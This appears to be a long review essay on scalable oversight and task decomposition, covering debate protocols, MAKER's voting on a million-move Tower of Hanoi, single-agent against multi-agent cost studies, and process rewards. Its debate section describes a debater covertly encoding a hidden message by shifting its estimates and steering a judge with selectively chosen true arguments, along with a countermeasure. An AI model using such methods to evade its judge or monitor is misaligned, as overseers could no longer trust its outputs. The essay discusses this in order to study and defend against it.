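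The proof assumes that the leaves are all different questions. If they were all the same question, one judgement would settle the whole tree, so checking a tree with many repeated leaves, like those in the row of cells, could take far fewer human judgements. The proof also treats human judgement as a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers have found much stronger protocols by using the internal structure of the computation being checked. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these methods would work for people, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgement, but they don't rule out other ways around the assumption.

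Under these assumptions, the depth of the tree largely determines how the required computation grows. If the depth grows like the logarithm of *n* and ρ stays constant, ρ^*d* is a fixed power of *n*, so the computation is polynomial. Low sensitivity greatly reduces the number of checks in these shallow trees. For a tree of width 99 with *N* leaves and ρ = 4, the number of checks grows only like *N*^0.30. If subquestions are only slightly easier than their parents, the depth can grow in proportion to *n*, and the computation is then exponential whenever ρ is above 1. Even if Alice claims unanimous support from 99 papers at every level, so that ρ is 1.98, a tree of 50 levels requires about 680 trillion checks before any repetition.

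### Correct verdicts with hidden purposes

All these protocols are designed to produce correct verdicts. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) object in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with true statements and still influence the judge in ways nobody asked for. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants the judge to believe that poor maintenance caused the damage. She may have dozens of honest arguments that the bridge is unsafe, and can choose the ones that also suggest poor maintenance.

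One case studied is doubly-efficient debate with cross-examination, where Alice estimates the probability of each step in a computation. The rules have to tolerate small errors, so she can convey a hidden message by shifting all her estimates slightly up or down. If the conclusion is no more sensitive to the estimates than in the simplest case, she can shift each one by almost 1/2,400 with practically no effect on her chance of winning. A single shift conveys almost no information, but the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. After roughly six million steps, ignoring a constant factor, she can convey a substantial part of the message.

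Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting Bob challenge the average of many estimates. Averaging cancels most of the random error but not deliberate shifts in one direction. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch shifts of 1/2,400. Alice's chance of winning is then at most 1 in 150 if she shifts her estimates, and at least 3 in 5 if she has a correct answer and reports honestly.

This protection requires many more human judgements. The published protocol needs about 20 million ratings to settle a dispute over a single step, so a window of 256 steps would need about five billion if each step took as many. Alice could also make smaller shifts over a longer computation. To detect shifts half as large, Bob would need a window four times as long. Holland and colleagues didn't test prover-estimator debate or the protocol for rejecting fragile arguments, but Alice still decides how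 to split each claim in both.

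## A million moves of the Tower of Hanoi: the price of errors

Spot checks are of little use when every step of an argument has to be right, because they could easily miss a single false step. Another approach is to make each step so reliable that the whole argument will probably be correct. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

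In this Tower of Hanoi puzzle, twenty disks of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs. The player has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This means moving the top nineteen to the spare peg, moving the largest to the third peg, and then moving the nineteen again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves.

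Cognizant, whose AI lab built MAKER, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that Apple researchers found leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. A model that gets 99.78% of moves right makes its first mistake after about 450 moves on average, and its chance of finishing the twenty-disk puzzle is about 1 in 10^1,003.

### One move per call

MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed rotation if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and a program passes these to the next call. The prompt doesn't grow as the puzzle progresses, because it leaves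 out all moves before the previous one.

The system queries the model several times for each move, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Before counting votes, it discards suspect answers, those longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to go in circles. About one in ten answers longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones.

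They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and set *k* to 3.

### How many votes a move needs

Let *p* be the probability that one call gives the right answer, and assume that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. If the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes, it must have received *w* + *k* votes, and the probability of that sequence is *p*^(*w*+*k*) (1 − *p*)^*w*. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. Every win for the wrong answer corresponds to a win for the right one in this way, so the right answer wins with probability

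1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

A task of *s* steps succeeds only if every vote turns out right. If each call handles *m* steps, there are *s*/*m* votes, and

probability of success = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*/*m*).

MAKER uses *m* = 1. For *p* = 0.99, the formula gives these chances of completing a task without an error:

| Lead required, *k* | A million steps | A billion steps |
|---|---|---|
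| 2 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 36% | Practically 0 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

For a 95% chance of success, the required lead *k* is 4 for a million steps and 6 for a billion. Raising *k* by one makes the wrong answer 99 times less likely to win relative to the right one, which is enough for a task about 99 times as long, so *k* grows only logarithmically with the number of steps *s*.

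Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a decision takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. If *c* is the cost of having the model carry out one step once, the whole task costs about

*c s k* / (2*p* − 1).

Since *k* grows like log *s*, the cost grows like *s* log *s*. In the example, a billion steps cost about 1,500 times as much as a million. Discarding suspect answers multiplies the cost by 1/*v*, where *v* is the share of answers the system keeps.

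Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves and used them to project how much each model would cost to run for a 95% chance of success.

| Model | Errors per move | *k* | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |

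Output tokens from gpt-4.1-nano cost a quarter as much as those from gpt-4.1-mini, but solving the puzzle with gpt-4.1-nano would cost twelve times as much. The researchers did not choose gpt-oss-20B, the cheapest option, because the service that ran it was less reliable. The formula gives about 3.2 million calls for gpt-4.1-mini.

In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks. MAKER would need a lead of only 8 votes to solve the 64-disk puzzle, but at the same price per call it would cost about $160 quadrillion. Almost all of that cost comes from the number of moves, which grows exponentially with the number of disks for any method that writes out every move.

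Voting also adds little elapsed time, because the votes for a move can run in parallel. The moves must run one after another, since each call starts from the position the previous one produced. At five seconds per move, a million moves would take about two months.

### Why longer pieces cost more

Suppose each call makes *m* moves, and two answers count as the same only if they agree on every move. A call gets every move right with probability *p*^*m*. For the rival answer, Meyerson and colleagues take a sequence with one particular mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*^(*m*−1). The ratio of the two probabilities is *p*/(1 − *p*), the same as for single moves, so voting works equally well.

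However, the two probabilities add up to only *p*^(*m*−1). The other calls contain different mistakes and rarely agree with one another, so their votes are wasted. The system needs 1/*p*^(*m*−1) calls for every useful vote. Each call costs *m* times as much as before, but there are only *s*/*m* pieces, so these factors cancel, and the total is about

*c s k* / (*p*^(*m*−1) (2*p* − 1)).

For a million steps, *p* = 0.99 and a 95% target, the cost grows as follows:

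| Moves per call | *k* | Cost, in units of one single-move call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 million |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 million |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 70 billion |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 × 10^49 |

The compute needed grows exponentially with *m*, but slowly at first. Pieces of ten moves need only 9% more compute than single moves, and in practice they might need less, because the formula leaves out the instructions that the model has to read at every call. Compute rises steeply only when pieces are much longer than a hundred moves, the average number the model makes before its first mistake. The formula supports short pieces, but it doesn't show that they have to be as short as possible. A better argument for single moves is that models often become less accurate as their context fills up, an effect the formula omits because it keeps *p* constant.

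### Can reliable steps be any cheaper?

Computer scientists had studied the logarithmic factor long before language models. If a program depends on *n* answers from an unreliable subroutine, it can ask for each answer about log *n* times and take the majority. Ben-David, Göös and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Amplification Necessary for Composition in Randomized Query Complexity?*, investigated when this extra cost is unavoidable. ("Amplification" here means repeating a computation to make it more reliable, and has nothing to do with iterated amplification.)

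The factor can be necessary when the program has to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. One wrong answer out of *n* changes the result, so each answer can have at most about a 1/*n* chance of being wrong, and each repetition only divides the chance of error by a constant. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the factor can also be necessary for a majority vote.

Finding out whether there is at least one yes never requires the number of tests to grow faster than the number of items. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether any of a million samples is contaminated, and its test is often wrong. It can test every sample a few times and then retest only those that looked contaminated. Fewer samples remain after each round, so the total number of tests stays proportional to the original number of samples.

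The Tower of Hanoi resembles the odd-or-even problem because a single wrong move ruins the solution. The theorem covers yes-or-no answers that a program combines, so it doesn't apply directly to a chain of moves, but it suggests that voting cannot do much better than *s* log *s*. A system that could recognise correct moves could do better, because it would ask again only after a wrong answer. This takes 1/*p* calls per move on average, or about 1.01 for *p* = 0.99, however long the task is. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of the design its theory recommends, but notes that the resemblance is only structural. The theory deals with deterministic checks, whereas MAKER samples the same model repeatedly.

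### Mistakes that voting cannot correct

The formulas assume that errors are independent. In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run would have contained about 22 mistakes, so most mistakes evidently didn't come from a few difficult positions.

The full puzzle contained some anyway. At step 10,241, the system needed 18 votes to decide. If errors were independent and occurred at the average rate, a vote this long would almost certainly never occur in a million moves. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, which made an illegal move look legal. These answers described the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two candidates. Across the whole run, the first two votes were both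 wrong much more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding misformatted answers reduced the number of such cases, and the researchers think this may have been critical to their success.

Voting makes matters worse if the model is usually wrong about a step. With *p* = 0.4, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning if it needs a three-vote lead, but less than a 2% chance if it needs a ten-vote lead. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The player must swap a row of *n* red pieces with a row of *n* blue ones by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the strategy. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle.

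| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting, *k* = 3 | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. Pushkin and Abbé say this is why voting on single moves works so well there. The length of the puzzle mattered less than whether it contained a bad step. With voting, for example, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces of each colour but none with 15.

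LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, gives the model a little more context. If the first votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and a vote among these predictions decides the disputed move. This helps because the model can struggle with a move when it starts there but not when it starts earlier. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started there, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. For 13 pieces, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution with o4-mini, nearly five times as many as voting alone.

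The comparison puts MAKER at a greater disadvantage than it seems to, because Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without a format check. MAKER's check for the Tower of Hanoi rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. On the hardest steps in Pushkin and Abbé's test, the models mostly lost or added a piece while copying a long row of the same colour, so the board came out the wrong length. Counting the pieces would have caught many of these mistakes, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent them.

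Errors can also occur between steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a digital fingerprint, in 196 dependent calls. One copy of the model coordinated the work, carrying four large numbers from call to call. Even when ordinary software did all the arithmetic, 71 runs with one provider produced no fingerprint, and only 21 of the other 34 produced the right one. When other copies of the model did the arithmetic, voting among three answers corrected most of their mistakes. The remaining failures occurred mainly because the coordinator, whose work was not checked by a vote, passed on wrong numbers.

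Removing the coordinator's earlier reasoning from its context made the success rate collapse, but MAKER's calls work without any history because the whole state fits into a short list and a program copies it.

### Writing a program instead

Anyone who can explain the strategy for the Tower of Hanoi can also have a computer carry it out. This Python program prints every move:

```
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
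    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(n, start, goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

move(20, 0, 1, 2)
```

A program that solves the puzzle also uses decomposition, since it splits moving *n* disks into moving *n* − 1 disks twice. But an ordinary computer carries out the steps within seconds and makes practically no mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models can write such a program even when they fail to write out the moves themselves. If writing the program takes about as many tokens as one of MAKER's answers, MAKER's overhead is a factor of about three million.

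Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether language models can execute very long tasks, not to solve the puzzle, and that the puzzle made the results easy to check. That is a fair defence of the experiment. But MAKER loses its advantage over a single model when that model is allowed to run code, as a developer who needs a long procedure carried out would normally allow.

Models can now write much larger programs. Import AI's *The bitter lesson for robotics* (2026) covers MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree, a 16,000-line program for analysing evolutionary trees, for $100 to $400. That is a small fraction of the projected cost of solving the Tower of Hanoi one call at a time.

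Meyerson and colleagues also see safety benefits in tiny steps. Each call has a narrow purpose that developers can audit, small models can do most of the work, and separate calls have less opportunity to collude. For this puzzle, though, a short program that solves it is easier to oversee than a million model calls. A person can understand the program in a few minutes, whereas looking at every move for one second would take twelve days. The safety argument is stronger for long tasks that no short program can do, such as assessing thousands of medical records.

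### Tasks without a fixed procedure

Such tasks lack much of what made voting work on the Tower of Hanoi. MAKER had a strategy that determined one right answer for every step, so it could count votes by exact match. Two good summaries of a medical record will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model decide which answers mean the same, but its mistakes would then affect every vote.

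They also tested a version that finds its own decomposition. Some calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats before further calls solve the parts and combine the results. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, it solved every test problem that involved multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits, more than the model solved by itself. A tree with five full levels of splitting has 31 junctions and 32 leaves. With *k* = 3, it would take about 750 to 940 calls to do a multiplication that a calculator can do instantly. The experiment shows that voting can help choose a decomposition, at least when every good decomposition leads to the same answer. Cognizant describes planning and generating ideas as the next step.

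Decomposition has helped with some less regular tasks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system that operates Android phones by dividing planning, deciding and acting among separate agents. Without this division, its success rate fell by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks. On short, single-screen tasks, the division made no significant difference.

Failures on open-ended tasks often begin with a bad decision, which reliable execution can't repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of six systems, most of them attempts to answer research questions. The typical fault appeared 18% of the way through a run, usually as a wrong decision or an invented fact. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. They judged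 that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Voting on each later step of such a run would make the agent carry out the wrong plan more reliably.

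## Teams of language-model agents against a single agent

MAKER split the Tower of Hanoi into a million calls because no single call could finish it. Developers also split tasks that one capable model could do alone. They give the parts to a team of agents, which are language models that work through many steps and use tools such as a search engine. Researchers can measure the overhead of decomposition directly by comparing the team with a single agent on the same task.

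### Spending more to find more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans how to answer a question and starts several subagents that search the web in parallel. Each subagent has its own context (the text a model can take into account) and returns a summary of what it found. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research tasks. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

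The comparison didn't control for the number of tokens used. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. We therefore can't infer from the 90.2% how a single agent would have done with as many tokens as the team. A single agent might have trouble using that many, though, because its context eventually fills up.

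Working in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. But early versions of the lead agent delegated poorly. They started fifty subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for multiple agents because it has fewer independent parts than research.

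The teams' advantage disappeared in a comparison with equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Each team had the same number of thinking tokens (the tokens a model writes while it reasons) as the single agent. With models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families, the single agent did at least as well as the teams unless its ability to use its context was seriously impaired.

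### Six kinds of task

Equal budgets don't always favour the single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their results. Centralised teams had a coordinator, agents in decentralised teams discussed the task with each other, and hybrid teams combined coordination with discussion. All agents had the same tools and instructions. Each team had the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total as the single agent, so each member had fewer.

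| Task | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%. The results for terminal commands and software come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

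In financial analysis, a team could have one agent study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and looked at each less thoroughly. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to do the crafting, and it used up much of its budget on messages between them.

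Kim and colleagues report that, at matched performance, independent teams used 58% more tokens than a single agent and hybrid teams used 515% more, or about 1.6 and 6.2 times as many. They also describe these percentages as counts of messages, so the figures are only a rough guide to compute.

Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The table supports this only loosely. A decentralised team improved on a single agent that already did 62.9% of the office work, and a centralised team did much worse than a single agent at terminal commands, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The rule also relies on an estimated effect of team size that could plausibly be zero. Whether a task's parts depend on each other seems more informative than the single agent's success rate. Financial analysis and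 Minecraft planning received almost the same complexity score, but only financial analysis has parts that agents can work on separately.

### When does a cheaper model pay for the overhead?

A team can also save money by giving its easier jobs to a cheaper model. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (Zettl and Gosmar, 2026) works out when this saving exceeds the cost of decomposition.

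Let one call to a strong model cost 1. Suppose a team writes α times as many tokens, and a cheap model writes a share *f* of them at *r* times the strong model's price. If we ignore the cost of reading input, the team costs

α[(1 − *f*) + *fr*].

This is less than 1 only if

*f* > (α − 1) / [α(1 − *r*)].

For example, if the team writes three times as many tokens as the single agent and the cheap model costs a fifth as much per token, the cheap model has to write more than 2/(3 × 0.8), or 83%, of the team's tokens for the team to save money. If the cheap model costs half as much, the team can't save money, because even a team of only cheap models would cost 1.5 times as much as the single agent. In general, decomposition can save money this way only if α is below 1/*r*.

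Zettl and Gosmar tested the formula on 135 programming tasks. Fifty asked for a single function and 85 for a class, a larger piece of code with several functions that work on shared data. The strong model was Claude Opus 5.5, and the cheap one was Claude Haiku 5.5, which cost a fortieth as much. In the team, one agent planned, another wrote the code, and a third reviewed it and gave the final version. The researchers kept the tasks and the models' reasoning effort the same and measured cost and time. The table shows the results for the classes, with median cost and time.

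| Arrangement | Runs solved | Cost per run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 90.2% | $0.0244 | 8.4 s |
| Cheap model alone | 52.5% | $0.0009 | 6.4 s |
| Strong model in all three roles | 87.8% | $0.0754 | 26.6 s |
| Strong coder, cheap planner and reviewer | 77.3% | $0.0305 | 20.8 s |

Over all 135 tasks, the uniform team, which used the strong model in every role, cost 3.22 times as much as a single call, took 3.24 times as long and solved no more tasks. The software that passed messages between agents caused hardly any of the delay, taking about 7 milliseconds per handover. The agents had to work one after another, so decomposition could not save time through parallel work.

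The mixed team cost 27% more than a single call, even though the cheap model wrote 74% of its tokens. The formula puts the break-even share at 68% for a team that writes 2.95 times as many tokens as a single call, as the uniform team did. But the cheap model reasoned at greater length, so the mixed team wrote 4.10 times as many tokens as the single call, which raises the break-even share to 78%. Each agent also had to read the task and the earlier work again, a cost the formula leaves out.

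Choosing one model for each whole task might be a better way to save money. Zettl and Gosmar calculate that always choosing the better of the two models could solve 94.3% of all runs at half the strong model's cost per solved task. The cheap model chose badly when the researchers asked it to decide. It assigned itself 87% of the runs on classes, and only 55% of all runs on classes succeeded.

All these tasks were small enough for the strong model to finish in seconds. The results give little reason to divide such tasks, but a reviewer might help more on a long project with unclear requirements.

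### Pieces to skip and pieces to reuse

Decomposition can cost less than a single call if an early step often makes the later ones unnecessary. Suppose checking a file for a problem costs one cent, fixing it costs four, and a single call that does both costs three whether or not there is a problem. If a share *p* of files needs fixing, the two-step process costs an average of 1 + 4*p* cents per file, so it is cheaper when fewer than half the files have the problem.

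*GHA-SMELLFIX* (Uchôa, Souza and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of process with files that tell GitHub how to test and release software automatically. It used 570 cases, each pairing a file with a possible flaw, such as a missing time limit. Half of the files had the flaw. In one design, a single agent looked for the flaw and fixed it, while in the other, one agent looked for it and called a second agent only if it found something. Both designs used the same models on the same cases.

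| Model | One agent, cost per 1,000 runs | Two agents, cost per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $42.04 | $14.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $14.44 | $10.35 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | $3.63 | $2.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.65 | $0.63 |

Dividing the task significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.4-nano, and DeepSeek's median time rose by more than five seconds. The costs are also based on medians. Judging by the detection results, the second agent ran in only about 43% of cases, so the median run probably stopped after the check and the average saving may be smaller than in the table. The designs also used different instructions, which could explain part of the difference.

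Solutions to parts of a task can also be easier to reuse than solutions to the whole task. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 809 tasks involving phone apps, office documents and scientific data. A task-level agent kept everything it had done in one context. A subtask-level agent planned one subtask, carried it out, summarised the result and then planned the next. Both could take at most 50 action steps. The subtask-level agent used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens as the task-level agent, depending on the model, and had an average success rate of 24.8%, compared with 22.1%.

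Feng and colleagues also compared the agents at equal compute, using a measure that gives each written token more weight when the agent has more text in its context. The task-level agent did better with the least compute, but the subtask-level agent overtook it at moderate amounts. The benefit varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, gained at most one percentage point on each of the three sets of tasks, although decomposition raised its token use by about 60%.

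The benefit grew when agents could save and reuse notes on how they had done something. With written notes, the subtask-level agent's average success rose to 26.7%, while the task-level agent's fell to 20.9%. In one task, an agent had to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopping cart. Notes on logging in, filtering a cart and placing an order would help with many other purchases, but a note on the whole task was too specific to reuse. The notes resemble the notebook in HCH, except that they record procedures instead of answers. A comparison that starts every task from scratch doesn't measure their value.

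### Growing contexts and imperfect handovers

An agent that handles one subtask may do better because it never has to deal with a very long context. But each summary passed between agents can leave out something the next step needs, as with the notes in relay programming. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their model, decomposition does better when a single agent loses more accuracy to its growing context than a team loses in handovers.

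The task succeeds only if every step does. Each step's loss is −log(probability of success), so the losses can be added up. A small loss is close to the probability of failure, so a loss of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failing.

In their example, an agent has to go through a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. Each step has a loss of 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context. For a single agent, the loss at step *t* is therefore

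0.007 + 0.002*t*,

which is 0.009 at the first step and 0.051 at the twenty-second.

Now suppose that a new agent takes over after every transaction, with a 300-token note from its predecessor. Each agent has 1,700 tokens in its context, so its loss is 0.0105. If each handover adds 0.02, the total is 0.0305 per transaction. The single agent's loss exceeds this from the twelfth transaction on. By then, the team has lost accuracy in eleven handovers, and it takes until the twenty-second transaction to make up for them.

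More generally, let *h* be the loss from a handover, *s* the length of the note, *k* the number of tokens each step adds and λ the loss per token. With a handover after every step, the team does better if the number of steps *L* satisfies

*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5.

The agents do much better here when they hand over the work less often. In a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h* / (λ*k*)), or 4.5 in the example. The table compares the chances of getting the whole ledger right.

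| Transactions | Single agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a longer context did no harm, λ would be zero and the single agent would do at least as well at any length. Anchan and Sen argue that the theorems favouring single agents assume a longer context does no harm, whereas results like MAKER's come from tasks where it does. MAKER passed along the exact position of the disks, which reduced *h* almost to zero.

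To test the model, Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance through ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The team changed agents every five transactions, and both systems had the same token limit per transaction. For 20 transactions, the single agent got the final balance right in 49 of 100 ledgers and the team in 64. For 50 transactions, the figures were 4 and 18, and for 100 they were 0 and 10.

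The model correctly predicted from separate measurements of the two losses that the team would win at all three lengths. This is only moderately strong support. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, but the researchers didn't test any ledger shorter than 20. Their estimate of the handover loss was also too uncertain to rule out zero, and they chose their analysis method after all the runs were complete.

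For a ledger of 20 transactions, the team wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly because of the notes. For 100 transactions, it wrote about the same number as the single agent but read 0.2 million tokens, compared with 2 million. A single agent rereads its whole history at each step, so its total reading grows with the square of the number of steps, whereas the team's grows in proportion to the number of steps. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent could get the same advantage by writing itself a summary and clearing its context. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a short program could compute these balances with very little computation.

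How much a long context hurts depends on the task. In an earlier test, the same model did arithmetic about as well with 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the question as without it, but it left out the required answer line in a quarter of its responses. How the task is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 had to process investors' transactions from long price tables. An expert-designed team raised its score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost 16% more than a vote among GPT-5's own answers. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much.

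### From small teams to deep trees

The overhead in these comparisons is usually a constant factor between one and six, and a team sometimes uses less compute than a single agent. A factor of three is well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano thought would almost certainly doom a method, but a company would still have little reason to accept it for programming tasks on which the team solves no more problems than a single call does.

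The factor is small partly because the teams are small. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, and Zettl and Gosmar used three. The overhead may increase with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but that total token use kept rising as more agents joined.

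The trees in the theory of HCH or debate may have dozens of levels, far more than any of these teams. Suppose that each agent in the planning, coding and reviewing team handed its work to another team of three, and that each added level again multiplied the cost by 3.2. Two levels would cost about 10 times as much as a single call, five levels about 340 times and ten levels about 110,000 times. The cost would grow much more slowly if the work became smaller at each level, as it does when someone adds up a list by repeatedly splitting it in half. We can't tell which of these would happen from measurements of one level.

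Researchers also need tasks they can score, and they want a single agent to have a reasonable chance of success. Such tasks rarely require a deep tree of subtasks. Researchers used programs or known answers to determine most of the scores, while Anthropic used a language model to grade research reports.

These experiments therefore measure whether decomposition is useful, not whether a person could judge each piece. The coder in Zettl and Gosmar's agent team still writes the whole class, so checking its work is about as hard as checking the output of a single call. Anthropic's subagents condense long searches into short reports, and a reader who sees only the reports can't tell what the subagents left out.

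The workflow-repair process comes closer to what an overseer would need, because its first agent gives a yes-or-no verdict on one specific flaw, which a person could check before the second agent changes anything. No one checked these verdicts in the experiment. The two-agent design made 55 unnecessary changes to files without the flaw, compared with 38 for the single agent, and more than half of these changes could have affected how the software was tested or released.

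## Mathematics: training on final answers against training on checked steps

Mathematics allows a direct comparison between training on final answers and training on checked steps. Many problems have a known answer, and a person can check each step of a solution. Researchers can therefore reward one model for its answers and another for its steps on the same problems, and measure the effect of the extra supervision.

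### What each reward costs

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64 and crosses out both sixes to get 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the model would get full marks. A process reward depends on whether each step is right, so the model would lose marks for crossing out the sixes.

Developers often train a separate network, called a reward model, to give these marks. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both kinds. An outcome reward model reads a question *q* and a whole solution *x*, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model reads the question and the solution so far, and estimates

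*p*ₜ = PRM([*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁], *x*ₜ),

the probability that step *t* is right.

Outcome labels take almost no work once the correct answer is known, because a program can compare any number of solutions with it. Process labels require a judgement for every step of every solution, even when several solutions address the same problem. At 30 seconds per judgement, labelling 100,000 ten-step solutions would take more than 8,000 hours.

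The 2024 paper replaces the human labellers with computation. A model completes a partial solution several times, and if none reaches the known answer, the partial solution probably contains a mistake. With eight completions per test, testing all ten steps would take 80 completions. The method instead finds the first mistake by repeatedly halving the range of steps it has to search, which takes about four tests, or 32 completions. However, it works only for problems with known answers, and it can miss wrong steps that still lead to the right answer, such as crossing out the sixes, after which a model will reach 1/4 every time.

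### The first comparisons

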